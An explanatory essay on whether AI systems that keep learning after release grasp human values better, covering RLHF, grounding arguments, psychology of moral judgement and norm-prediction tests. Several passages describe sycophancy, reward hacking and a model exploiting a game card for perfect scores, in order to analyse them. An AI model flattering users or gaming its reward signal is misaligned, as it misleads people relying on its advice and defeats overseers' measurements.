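# Does learning from ongoing interaction change how well AI systems grasp human values?

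## What it means to grasp human values, and how an AI system can keep learning

Large language models are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Companies adjust them further and offer them as assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these assistants every day what would be kind, fair or unwise, and observers disagree about how much understanding the answers reflect. Some think human writing already contains most of what there is to know about human values, so a large enough model will learn it. Others think text leaves something out, and that an AI system would need to have a body, interact with people, or keep learning after its release.

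Both parts of the question are ambiguous. "Grasping values" can mean predicting people's judgements, reasoning well about a case, or acting in line with those values. "Continuing to learn" can mean anything from adding a line to a notes file to changing the network itself. Experimental results for one combination often don't apply to another.

### Three senses of grasping values

Suppose a woman asks an AI system, as she might ask a friend, for an opinion on her plan to leave a steady job and open a café. She is clearly excited. In the plan, every table is full from the first week, and one line of the spreadsheet lists her father's retirement savings as starting capital, without comment.

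Value knowledge is accuracy in predicting what people want, approve of or judge right. A system with good value knowledge would predict that she hopes for encouragement, that she would thank anyone who gave it, and that most people think a good friend ought to mention the tables. These predictions favor different replies, so it matters which of them a test or a feedback button records. If she clicks thumbs-up a minute after the reply, the button records her immediate approval. She could feel quite differently about the same reply a year later if the café has closed.

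Moral competence is reaching appropriate judgements because of the considerations that bear on them, even when nobody has pointed those considerations out. The father's savings are an obvious test. A system might always answer correctly, when asked, that it is wrong to gamble a parent's pension without the parent's informed consent, yet review the whole spreadsheet without raising the issue. That system has the value knowledge but lacks the competence. Another system might object to this plan only because it criticises every business plan. A tester can check for competence by changing the facts, so that the father is rich and offered the money himself, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The tester can then change something irrelevant, such as the woman's tone, and check that the verdict stays the same. This is roughly why a roadmap led by Google DeepMind researchers proposes testing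 for moral competence rather than for acceptable-looking answers.

Grasping values also involves acting on what is known. Suppose a bank pastes the woman's plan into the same system and gets an accurate list of the plan's defects, but when she pastes it in herself, she gets congratulations. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Knowing more about human values doesn't fix this and could make it worse, because a system that predicts more accurately what she hopes to hear can flatter her more effectively.

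In practice, competence and action are hard to distinguish. When a reply omits the father's savings, an observer can't tell from the reply alone whether the system missed the problem or detected it and left it out. Comparing the bank's answer with the woman's is one way to find out.

### How a model learns, and what the learning changes

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections each have a numerical weight. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, describes training as adjusting those weights until the network responds usefully. Some of what people loosely call learning does not change the weights.

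| Way of learning | What changes | How fast | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the weights, starting from random values | Weeks or months | Every user |
| Post-training | The weights, usually by smaller amounts | Days or weeks, in batches before release | Every user |
| Learning within one conversation | Only the text that the model is processing | At once | One user, until the conversation ends |
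| Persistent memory | Stored notes or a profile | Between one session and the next | Usually one user |
| Live updating | The weights of a model already in use | Hours or days | Every user who shares those weights |

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It might continue the café message with a sensible reply, or with a second message from another would-be café owner. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

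RLHF usually begins with people comparing two responses to the same prompt and marking the one they prefer. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses in place of a human rater. In the standard version, if the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

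If one response scores a point higher than another, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. Developers fit the scores so that these chances match the raters' choices. Then the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

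The formula doesn't record why a rater preferred A. If raters liked a candid reply about the café partly for its warm opening line, both warmth and candour will tend to raise a reply's score. The language model can then score well by being warmer and no longer candid. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Reward hacking often leads to sycophancy, but a model can also do it without flattery, for example by padding its answers.

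On-policy data, which the current version of the model produces, helps with some of this. As training changes a model, its responses move away from the ones that raters originally compared, and the reward model's scores become guesses. Fresh ratings of the current model's responses correct the guesses that people would disagree with, but they don't help when people like the flaw. If the woman with the café plan prefers the flattering reply, she will favor it in a fresh rating too.

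Within a conversation, the model learns instead from its context window, the text it can process at once. Everything the woman has typed is in that window and shapes the next reply. If she writes that she wants blunt criticism, the model's tone can change immediately. The window can be very large. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, could hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Transformer puts at 25 novels. Once the conversation ends, none of it carries into the next one unless another part of the product has stored it.

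Persistent memory provides that storage by keeping notes in a database and putting the relevant ones back into the context window later, so a line such as "prefers blunt feedback" changes replies to this user only. Notes are also easy to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network's weights. It is fairly clear what a note can add to value knowledge, but less clear what it can add to moral competence. A note can record that the father is retired, but the model still has to connect that fact with a line in a spreadsheet.

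Live updating changes a model's weights based on use, so it affects everyone who shares those weights. When a company serves one model to everybody, a lesson from one group of users changes the replies that all the others get. A company could instead keep a small set of extra weights for each customer on top of a common frozen model. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) proposes something similar, a personal model that keeps learning to emulate one user's values and preferences. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes that this kind of individual learning would result in at least as many models as users. The choice between shared and individual weights matters particularly for values, because a shared model that learned from the café owner that people like bluntness would be wrong about many of them.

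### Embodied, interactive and ongoing

Arguments that text is not enough often treat three properties as one. An embodied system senses and acts through a physical body. Interactive learning uses exchanges that the system's behaviour shapes. Ongoing learning continues after release.

Learning can be embodied, interactive or ongoing without being the other two. If developers train a warehouse robot on recordings of human workers and then stop training it, the robot is embodied, but its learning was neither interactive nor ongoing. RLHF is interactive, since people react to the model's own responses, but it needs no body and ends before release. If a model trained every night on that day's newspapers, its learning would be ongoing, but it would have no body and no influence over what it read.

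So a good argument for one property may not support the others. If understanding hunger requires a body that gets hungry, nightly updates from chat logs won't provide that understanding. If the problem is that text doesn't include people's corrections of the system's own mistakes, RLHF already provides some of those corrections before release, and the open question is how much further corrections would help.

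An AI system can also learn from experience without learning from people. Rich Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast with the two founders, describes these agents as learning from their own experience "rather than from us". Such an agent might become very good at running cafés without gathering any evidence about whether a daughter should risk her father's pension on one.

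### Where things stand in December 2026

At the end of 2025, Wilf-Townsend wrote that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. Several already had memory features, and some narrow products learned faster. The coding company Cursor, for example, was updating its Tab model several times a day. User feedback reached general-purpose models slowly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and then releases it. Telling an assistant that it did well doesn't change the weights of the model in use.

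That picture still holds in December 2026. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a November 2026 paper, treats the frozen model as the normal case. It shows a language model rewriting its own weights in experiments, not in a product that learns from its users.

Musk's Grok 4.20 comes closest to being an exception. AIGazine reported a weekly cycle in early 2026 of releasing the model, collecting user feedback, training on it and testing the result. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reported that Musk had confirmed weekly upgrades and asked users for feedback. Neither site is a strong source, and neither shows how much users' reactions contributed to each upgrade. Even if both reports are accurate, people used a fixed version between releases, so this looks more like very quick post-training than continuous learning.

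Developers have reasons not to let models keep learning after release. If every bit of feedback changed the weights, hostile users could teach a model racism, and Transformer adds that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another reason is that testing assumes the model stays fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is the loss of certification, since every benchmark report and safety review refers to one exact set of weights. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* extends the point to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, where many existing techniques also assume a single unchanging base model.

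The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also outlines how values in particular could go wrong. Many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request, so a model that updated on user satisfaction could learn over thousands of conversations that giving in is usually right, and then give in when it isn't. This scenario is hypothetical, but it doesn't require an attacker. The same process could make an assistant less willing to criticise café plans.

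By contrast, *Position* (2026) argues that a deployed system of limited capacity should keep learning whenever it keeps receiving a reward signal, because its circumstances keep changing. The paper's examples of such signals include engagement with recommendations and the rate at which programmers accept suggestions. This is a reasonable argument about performance on the signal, but it doesn't establish whether engagement or acceptance tracks what people value.

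Commercial interest is growing anyway. In *The plural of intelligence*, Noeri, a company that raised $110 million in November 2026, promises businesses specialised AIs that "keep learning from real work". This is the company's description of its own product, and the improvement it advertises includes better tools and coordination as well as better models. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, one of the two people behind Noeri's vision statement, had warned at Davos in January that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if models keep learning after release.

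AI systems have become better at learning from practice in at least one setting. In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), leading models played an obscure card-based game up to 30 times and were encouraged to take notes, but did not improve. By late 2026 this had changed. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten games. However, a game gives the system a score, unlike the woman with the café plan.

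### A comparison that would answer the question

The cleanest test would compare two copies of the same model, one left unchanged and one that learns from people for some months, through memory or changes to its weights. Both would then respond to new cases, and the experimenters would score the responses on a measure independent of the feedback. For café plans, strangers could judge the replies without knowing which copy wrote them, or the people who asked could judge the advice a year later. If the experimenters trained one copy on thumbs-up clicks and then scored both copies by thumbs-up clicks, a higher score would show only that the training had worked.

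Using the same model on both sides of the comparison matters because newer models often start out better. In the July results from Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored their predecessors, but the whole gain was present from the first game, so none of it came from practice. An independent measure can also fail. In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved perfect scores in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the testers then banned. A panel that rewarded any mention of risk would have the same weakness, since a model could add a stock warning to every reply.

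A third copy would make the experiment much more informative. It would get the same amount of extra material without interaction, such as a written guide to what its users care about or transcripts of other people's conversations. Without this copy, an apparent gain from interaction could come only from having more data. Epoch AI similarly gave its models a strategy guide, which added between 2 and 3.5 objectives out of 21 (a more detailed guide later added more).

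If the copy that learned from people gets higher ratings from its users but lower ratings from the panel, it has mainly learned what people reward. If it gets higher ratings from the panel and the third copy doesn't, it learned something about people's values from the interaction that the extra text did not provide.

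## Philosophical arguments that understanding values takes experience

Some philosophers and scientists would expect the frozen copy in that comparison to lack something, however well it scored, but they disagree about what. Some think words mean nothing to a system that has only encountered other words. Others think moral judgement depends on feeling, on practice, or on seeing what one's actions lead to. Each argument implies that a system would need a different kind of experience.

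### Meaning

The modern debate goes back to the philosopher John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) retells it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, receives Chinese characters and follows a manual that tells him which characters to send back. His answers convince native speakers, but he understands none of the characters. Searle thought any computer running a program is in the same position.

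In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed a narrower puzzle, the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the symbols inside a machine could mean anything without a person to interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) illustrates this with Harnad's example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry leads only to more entries, so the learner never finds out which character stands for a horse.

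Applied to values, the argument goes like this:

1. A model trained on text meets words only in relation to other words.
2. Relations among words don't settle what any of the words is about.
3. So nothing inside the model is about hunger, promises or pensions, except as readers interpret it.
4. A system with no internal states about those things can't understand values that concern them.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. The octopus, which can't see either island, taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting the messages. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of the castaways. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it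 can't give any useful advice.

This was a poor forecast about language models, because models trained on a large share of the internet, rather than on two people's chat, give sensible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière already made this point in 2023, and in their version of the story the castaways might never detect the octopus. The remaining claim is about meaning, and no test of the answers could refute it.

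Two recent papers argue in different ways that understanding values takes experience. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models learn patterns in human language about the world rather than in the world itself. On this view, people can check a sentence against how things are, but a model never can. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models lack the intentions that determine which of an expression's many possible meanings applies.

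### Coelho Mollo and Millière's reply

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They think much of the confusion comes from using "grounding" for five different things.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with the word "hunger" |
|---|---|---|
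| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Hunger" and people's actual hunger |
| Sensorimotor | A word and stored sensations or movements | "Hunger" and a stored feeling of an empty stomach |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Hunger" and "food" |
| Communicative | Two speakers' understanding of an exchange | Agreeing that "I'm starving" means "let's have lunch" |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | "Hunger" and a database entry on malnutrition |

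They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem, since the other kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. Tying "hunger" to a stored feeling of an empty stomach helps only if the stored feeling is already about hunger. This counts against Harnad's own solution, which was to tie symbols to sensory representations.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) uses teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation through function, to explain what makes a state about something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about the fire that causes it, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire because it has no such function, but a brain cell that evolution favoured for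 detecting edges misrepresents what is there when it fires and there is no edge.

Text meets the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in this chain of testimony.

The second condition is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word, so success and failure depend only on language. RLHF adds a standard beyond language because the raters apply norms such as truthfulness. If a rater marks an answer down for naming the wrong capital, a fact about the world has helped determine which internal states training preserves, and those states acquire the function of getting such facts right. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, just as prey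 animals' alarm states represent predators even though harmless things often trigger them.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) supports this step. Pretraining favours probable text, so it discourages nonsense only to the extent that the nonsense is improbable, whereas human feedback discourages it for being nonsense.

The claim about bodies and senses follows from the same two conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for it with a thought experiment and some real systems. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does from birth. A network trained on millions of these recordings would link "hunger" to sights, sounds and movements far more richly than any text-trained model could. But it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives, so rich sensory data isn't sufficient.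 CLIP, a real model that matches pictures to captions, fails for a similar reason, since nothing in its training sets a standard of truth about the world.

A robot body doesn't automatically help either. In the SayCan project, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures never trained the language model, so the body made no difference to what the model's states were about. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that an agent in a virtual room achieved reference when it learned the names of unfamiliar objects and earned rewards for picking up the right ones.

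In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robots more interesting than SayCan. Developers now train some models on images, language and movements together, so certain internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. This gives embodiment a larger role, though the training history is still what grounds those states.

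Their conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because they say a model can have states about the world without understanding anything. Their clearest case is truthfulness, where the rater's judgement can be checked against the facts, but no comparable fact settles whether a daughter may risk her father's pension on a café. Extending the account from words like "uranium" to words like "unfair" would require a theory of what makes moral judgements correct, which they don't offer.

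### The 2026 criticism

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that teleosemantics gained its credibility from animal cases. A frog whose visual system mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry, so the world itself selects the frog's internal states. A language model faces no such test. Instead, a human rater scores a text by comparing it with her own beliefs. Cojocariu concludes that the rater is in contact with the world and the model only borrows that contact. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that fine-tuning directs a model's representations toward human beliefs instead of toward the world.

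Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, is more sympathetic. Rhee accepts that models can inherit reference through language but thinks reference involves more than a single link between word and thing. For humans, Rhee argues, it also involves memories, feelings, distinctions and corrections, and a model has at best a derivative version of it.

This criticism is serious for knowledge about coconuts, because everyone could be wrong about coconuts, and a system whose states track only people's beliefs would then be wrong too. But knowledge about values is about people's attitudes, so if fine-tuning does make a model's states track those attitudes, they track roughly the right thing.

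The objection still applies to moral competence. If no rater notices the father's savings in the café spreadsheet, training on their rankings does nothing to teach the model to detect them. And a state that training selected because it tracks raters' approval would also help a model flatter them.

If the meaning argument were sound, a model would need sensors, according to Harnad, or access to what speakers intend, according to Bender and Koller. The second suggests some interaction with speakers, but neither requires learning to continue indefinitely. Henry Molaison, the patient known as H.M., could form almost no new conscious memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he went on speaking normally, and nobody concluded that his words had lost their meaning.

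### Feeling

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gave the best-known version of the argument from feeling in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed part of his patient Elliot's frontal lobes along with a tumour. Elliot remained intelligent and did well on tests of social and moral reasoning, but his life fell apart. He put his savings into a business venture that friends had warned him against and went bankrupt. He seemed to feel very little about any of it.

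Damasio's explanation was that past outcomes leave traces in the body, which he called somatic markers. When people consider an option that once went badly, they get a bad gut feeling about it before they start reasoning. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea with a card game in which two decks had large wins but larger losses, and two others had smaller wins but made money overall. Healthy players began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, apparently before they could say what was wrong with it. Patients with damage like Elliot's didn't, and they kept choosing the bad decks.

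In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio extended this to machines. They proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials full of sensors, which would have to keep their own internal states within safe limits as living bodies do. As an argument about values, the reasoning is roughly:

1. Things matter to a creature only if its own condition can get better or worse.
2. Feelings are how a creature registers that condition and lets it guide choice.
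3. Grasping that something matters to another person draws on knowing what mattering feels like.
4. Today's models have nothing at stake, so they can describe what matters to people but can't grasp it.

If knowing values required feeling, people who don't seem to feel the force of moral rules should get the rules wrong. Elliot got them right, but the evidence on psychopathy, a condition that psychologists associate with shallow emotion and lack of remorse, is less clear. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten others and found that the psychopathic group failed to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. They tended to condemn everything, perhaps to make a good impression. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many of the listed acts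 other people considered morally wrong. Overall psychopathy scores then didn't predict how well the prisoners identified those acts.

There are reasons to be careful about treating that as good evidence that people can understand values without much feeling. Psychologists diagnose psychopathy partly from antisocial behaviour, so bad behaviour among psychopathic people is not an independent finding. It is also unclear how much feeling they lack. Joseph Newman and colleagues found in 2010 that psychopathic prisoners, whose fear responses are otherwise weak, had responses that looked normal when the task directed their attention to the threat. The evidence from the card game is disputed too. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail in 2004, most who chose well could already say which decks were better, so the sweating may not have come before the knowledge.

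On balance, the human cases suggest that feeling has more to do with acting on values than with knowing them. This is less of a problem for machines, because their motivation can come from training. A model can be trained to warn people about risky investments whether or not it dreads poverty. A defender of Man and Damasio could fairly reply that such a model gives warnings because training rewarded them, and that it would stop if the rewards changed. But a robot with a stake in its own survival has a similar problem, since caring about its battery would not necessarily lead it to care about a stranger's father. Man and Damasio recognise this and suggest linking the robot's feelings to those of others. The robot's concern for others would then come mostly from that link, rather than from its stake in its own survival.

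If the argument succeeds, it requires a body, or at least an internal condition that can really deteriorate. It also gives some role to interaction, because other people's feelings have to reach the machine somehow. It doesn't obviously require lifelong learning, since a body can regulate its temperature for a lifetime without learning anything new about temperature. Feeling may even matter most early on. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered frontal brain damage before the age of 16 months. Unlike Elliot, they did poorly on moral reasoning as well as in life. Two patients are weak evidence, but the finding fits the idea that people need feelings more to acquire moral knowledge than to retain it. For an AI system, the argument would then apply to how it is trained.

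### Practice

Aristotle compared becoming good to learning a craft, since people become just by acting justly, as they become builders by building. He likened those who only discuss virtue to patients who listen carefully to the doctor but don't follow the prescription. He also remarked, in a line that now brings language models to mind, that beginners can recite the words of a science without yet knowing it, because the knowledge has to become part of them.

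Modern philosophers have added a reason why people can't learn values from talk alone. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody could write down what virtue requires as a set of rules, because applying even a carefully written code mechanically would be plainly wrong in some cases. A kind person sees that one situation calls for bluntness and another for silence, without working it out from a formula. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how such perception might develop. A novice follows rules, a competent performer chooses a plan and feels responsible for how it turns out, and an expert responds to the situation without consulting rules. They thought ethical skill develops in the same way as skill at driving or chess.

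The combined argument is:

1. Good moral judgement means seeing what matters in a particular case.
2. No set of rules captures what matters in every case.
3. Whatever rules can't capture, a learner can acquire only through practice and correction.
4. Text contains rules and other people's verdicts, but no practice.
5. So a learner who has only text can't acquire good moral judgement.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. Besides rules, text contains novels, court judgments, advice columns and long quarrels about who treated whom badly, and a neural network learns from these cases without turning them into a set of rules. McDowell's argument is good against the hope of making a model virtuous by giving it a list of principles, but much weaker against a network whose skill, like a person's, doesn't consist of a list. The next section describes how researchers have tested how well text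 conveys everyday norms.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and propose that human norm-following is itself the completion of learned patterns. In their theory people don't usually calculate which action has the best results. They answer, mostly without noticing, the question of what someone like them does in a situation like this one. The mechanism works much like a language model. A person takes in an observation $o_t$, brings to mind relevant thoughts and memories $z_t^{(1)}, \dots, z_t^{(K)}$, and then produces an action by continuing the pattern:

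$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid o_t, z_t^{(1)}, \dots, z_t^{(K)})$$

Here $p$ is the person's pattern-completion network, and $\sim$ means that the action is drawn from the probabilities $p$ assigns. In the paper's example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, the likely continuation is that she eats the banana instead. She doesn't need to be reminded not to eat the plate, because that knowledge is already in the network.

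Under this theory, a norm can therefore be stored either explicitly or implicitly. People can put explicit norms, such as laws, into words, and these norms guide behaviour when someone recalls them. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand in conversation, are hard to put into words and are stored in the network itself. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit, which is close to Aristotle's idea of habituation. The theory also treats approval and disapproval as information about what people accept, whereas a standard reinforcement-learning account would treat them as rewards to maximise.

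If this theory is right, the objection that a language model "merely" completes patterns is much weaker, since people do the same. But the theory can't settle whether text alone is enough. Leibo and colleagues start from adults who already know their culture and deliberately leave open how children learn it. They assume that a model trained on enough cultural material is a good stand-in for what those adults share, which is the point in dispute. The theory also explains conformity better than it explains criticism. In a town where everyone expects parents to fund their children's ventures, the familiar pattern would be to use the father's savings without comment, but moral competence might mean questioning that pattern.

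In her work on moral testimony, Alison Hills distinguishes getting the right verdict from understanding it. In a 2009 paper she describes Eleanor, who wonders whether eating meat is wrong, asks a trustworthy friend, and adopts the friend's answer. Even if the answer is right, Eleanor lacks moral understanding because she can't explain in her own words why eating meat is wrong or work out what follows when the facts change. Paulina Sliwa replies that people ask friends for moral advice all the time and that often nothing is wrong with doing so. Both can be right, since taking advice may be sensible without producing understanding.

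A model that learned from ratings to disapprove of something, without learning why, would be in Eleanor's position. But Eleanor would fix this by thinking about the reasons, not by gaining a body or years of practice. A tester can also check for the skills Hills lists by altering the café plan and looking at the model's explanation as well as its verdict.

The rest of the practice argument does support interaction. Someone who practises makes their own choices and gets corrected, which isn't quite the same as reading about other people's choices. RLHF already provides a crude version of this before release. But Aristotle also warns that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players, depending on how they practise and who teaches them. Similarly, more training on thumbs-up clicks could make an AI system better at flattering users.

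Aristotle's ideal of virtue counts partly against learning that never stops. He required a virtuous person to act from a firm and unchanging character, and would have counted value drift as a failure. He also thought that practical wisdom comes with age, because it concerns particular situations and people need time to meet enough of them. But a settled character can handle new situations, just as a fluent speaker can recognise that an unfamiliar sentence is ungrammatical without learning more grammar.

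### Consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make a more practical argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their complaint about human feedback is about timing. If a model writes a cake recipe and a rater approves it, the rater has judged the recipe without anyone baking the cake. Their argument, slightly simplified, has four steps:

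1. Human data records what people already know and believe.
2. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.
3. So a system trained on human data and ratings never learns what its own actions bring about.
4. A system that doesn't learn this can't discover that people were wrong or find actions better than the ones they already know.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn over long periods of interaction from signals in their environment, such as a user's heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. People's reports can also count if they concern consequences, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it tasted good.

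This fits the café case well, since what matters to the father comes months or years after his daughter's thumbs-up. But the third step is too strong. Text describes many consequences, including those for people who opened restaurants and lost their parents' money. A model can learn from these accounts that such plans often fail, just as a sensible friend can without having caused such a loss. But text written before the model was in use can't record the effects of the model's own advice. If millions of people ask the same system, it might encourage thousands of similar cafés in the same year, or people might trust its encouragement more than they would trust a friend's. To learn about effects like these, somebody has to look at what happens after the advice.

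A harder problem is that observing an outcome doesn't settle whether it was good. Suppose the café survives but the father never forgives his daughter. An agent rewarded for revenue would treat that as a success. Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide which measurements the agent pursues, so that a person who asks to get fitter might end up with a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. This is sensible, and it means that people judge after the fact instead of before. But it also brings back human approval, with the familiar risk that the agent learns to please users instead of helping them. Even a genuine outcome can mislead, because one café failing in one year doesn't show whether the advice was bad, the street was wrong or the landlord charged too much.

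If the argument works, understanding values requires interaction with an environment but not a physical body, since a software agent can send an email and see what comes back. This argument comes closer than the others to requiring learning after release, because some consequences appear only once people use a system. Even so, a company could follow up a sample of users for a year, train a new version on the results and freeze it again. For advice about pensions, updating the model's weights every night would add little, because the evidence takes years to arrive.

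### The case for learning that never stops

Even if all four arguments are sound, they allow for a system that learns from experience and then stops learning. To conclude that it must keep learning indefinitely, we also need to assume that the world or people's values keep changing in ways that matter.

In Cojocariu's best example, settlers on Mars bring a language model trained on Earth. "Outside" now means a lethal vacuum, "heavy" and "light" shift with the weaker gravity, and dust storms replace rain. The settlers' language adapts as their lives change, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air. A model's grasp of values could become outdated in the same way. A model trained on the writing of 1950 would have learned a good deal about cruelty and kindness, but some of its advice for married women would be startling today.

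Change on this scale requires new learning, but not necessarily a body or live updating. In Cojocariu's story, the model would begin to catch up once a later training set included the settlers' new writing. A settler could also tell the model about the vacuum.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes inheriting the results of past corrections from being able to correct new errors. The word "fever", for instance, reflects long adjustment among doctors, thermometers and records, and a model inherits the results of that adjustment through text. To catch a new error, it also needs what Reynolds calls corrective control, a way to detect and repair new mismatches with the facts as they arise. Reynolds assigns corrective control to the whole arrangement of model, tools, records and reviewers. This matters here because it means a model can correct itself without changing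 its weights, as when it writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the fault.

So needing live correction doesn't by itself mean needing continual learning. The correction also has to come from something sufficiently independent of the answer being checked, such as a program that fails when run, rather than a user who hopes to hear that her plan is brilliant. Reynolds predicts that feedback based on human preferences should improve a system's conversation before it improves the accuracy of its answers.

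Leibo and colleagues' theory provides the best argument for changing a model's weights. Some norms shift quickly. They cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority reached about a quarter of the group. An operator could write an explicit new norm into a model's notes, but implicit norms are hard to put into words, and in the theory they tend to override explicit norms when the two conflict. A note saying that people now find a certain joke cruel might therefore not outweigh all the training text in which people laughed at it. The argument isn't decisive, because examples in the context window can convey some things that a stated rule can't, and retraining every few months would keep up with norms that take years to change.

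Studies of people with amnesia provide a rough test of the stronger claim that a mind that stops learning loses its grasp of values. Carl Craver and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with severely impaired memory for events still made moral judgements, and that vividly imagining a dilemma influenced them much as it does other people. The same year, Cornelia McCormick and colleagues found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for new memories, were more reluctant than healthy people to accept harming one person to save several. Neither group seems to have lost its grasp of values. The comparison with frozen models is imperfect because people with amnesia can still form habits and had decades of ordinary life before their injuries.

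Even if a model did keep learning from its users, it might not learn their community's norms. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, disapproval teaches norms largely because other people see it or hear about it. When someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the friend learns what the community expects of prime ministers. Others in the community don't see a thumbs-up in a private chat. It shows only what one person liked, so a system could collect many of them without learning what the woman's neighbours, or her father, would think of the advice.

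## Tests of what models learn about values from text

Models trained on text are very good at predicting how people judge everyday behaviour, which suggests that learning everyday norms doesn't require a body or a social life. They have done less well on tests of moral competence, and researchers disagree about how much accurate predictions matter.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

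In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues used 555 scenarios that combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations, such as reading on a bus or flirting in church. In 2023, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios for how appropriate the behaviour was, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5, a leading model in early 2025, five times to estimate the average American rating of every scenario, and averaged its answers.

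GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings. Their typical error on a scenario was 0.68 points, smaller than that of any of the 555 participants. Three later models were almost as accurate.

| Model | Average miss, in points | Participants it outperformed | The same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
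| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5's answers explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5's (91%), so they captured the differences between scenarios better, but they missed by more on average. Claude Sonnet 4's answers explained 82% and clustered at a few values such as 4.25 and 7.85.

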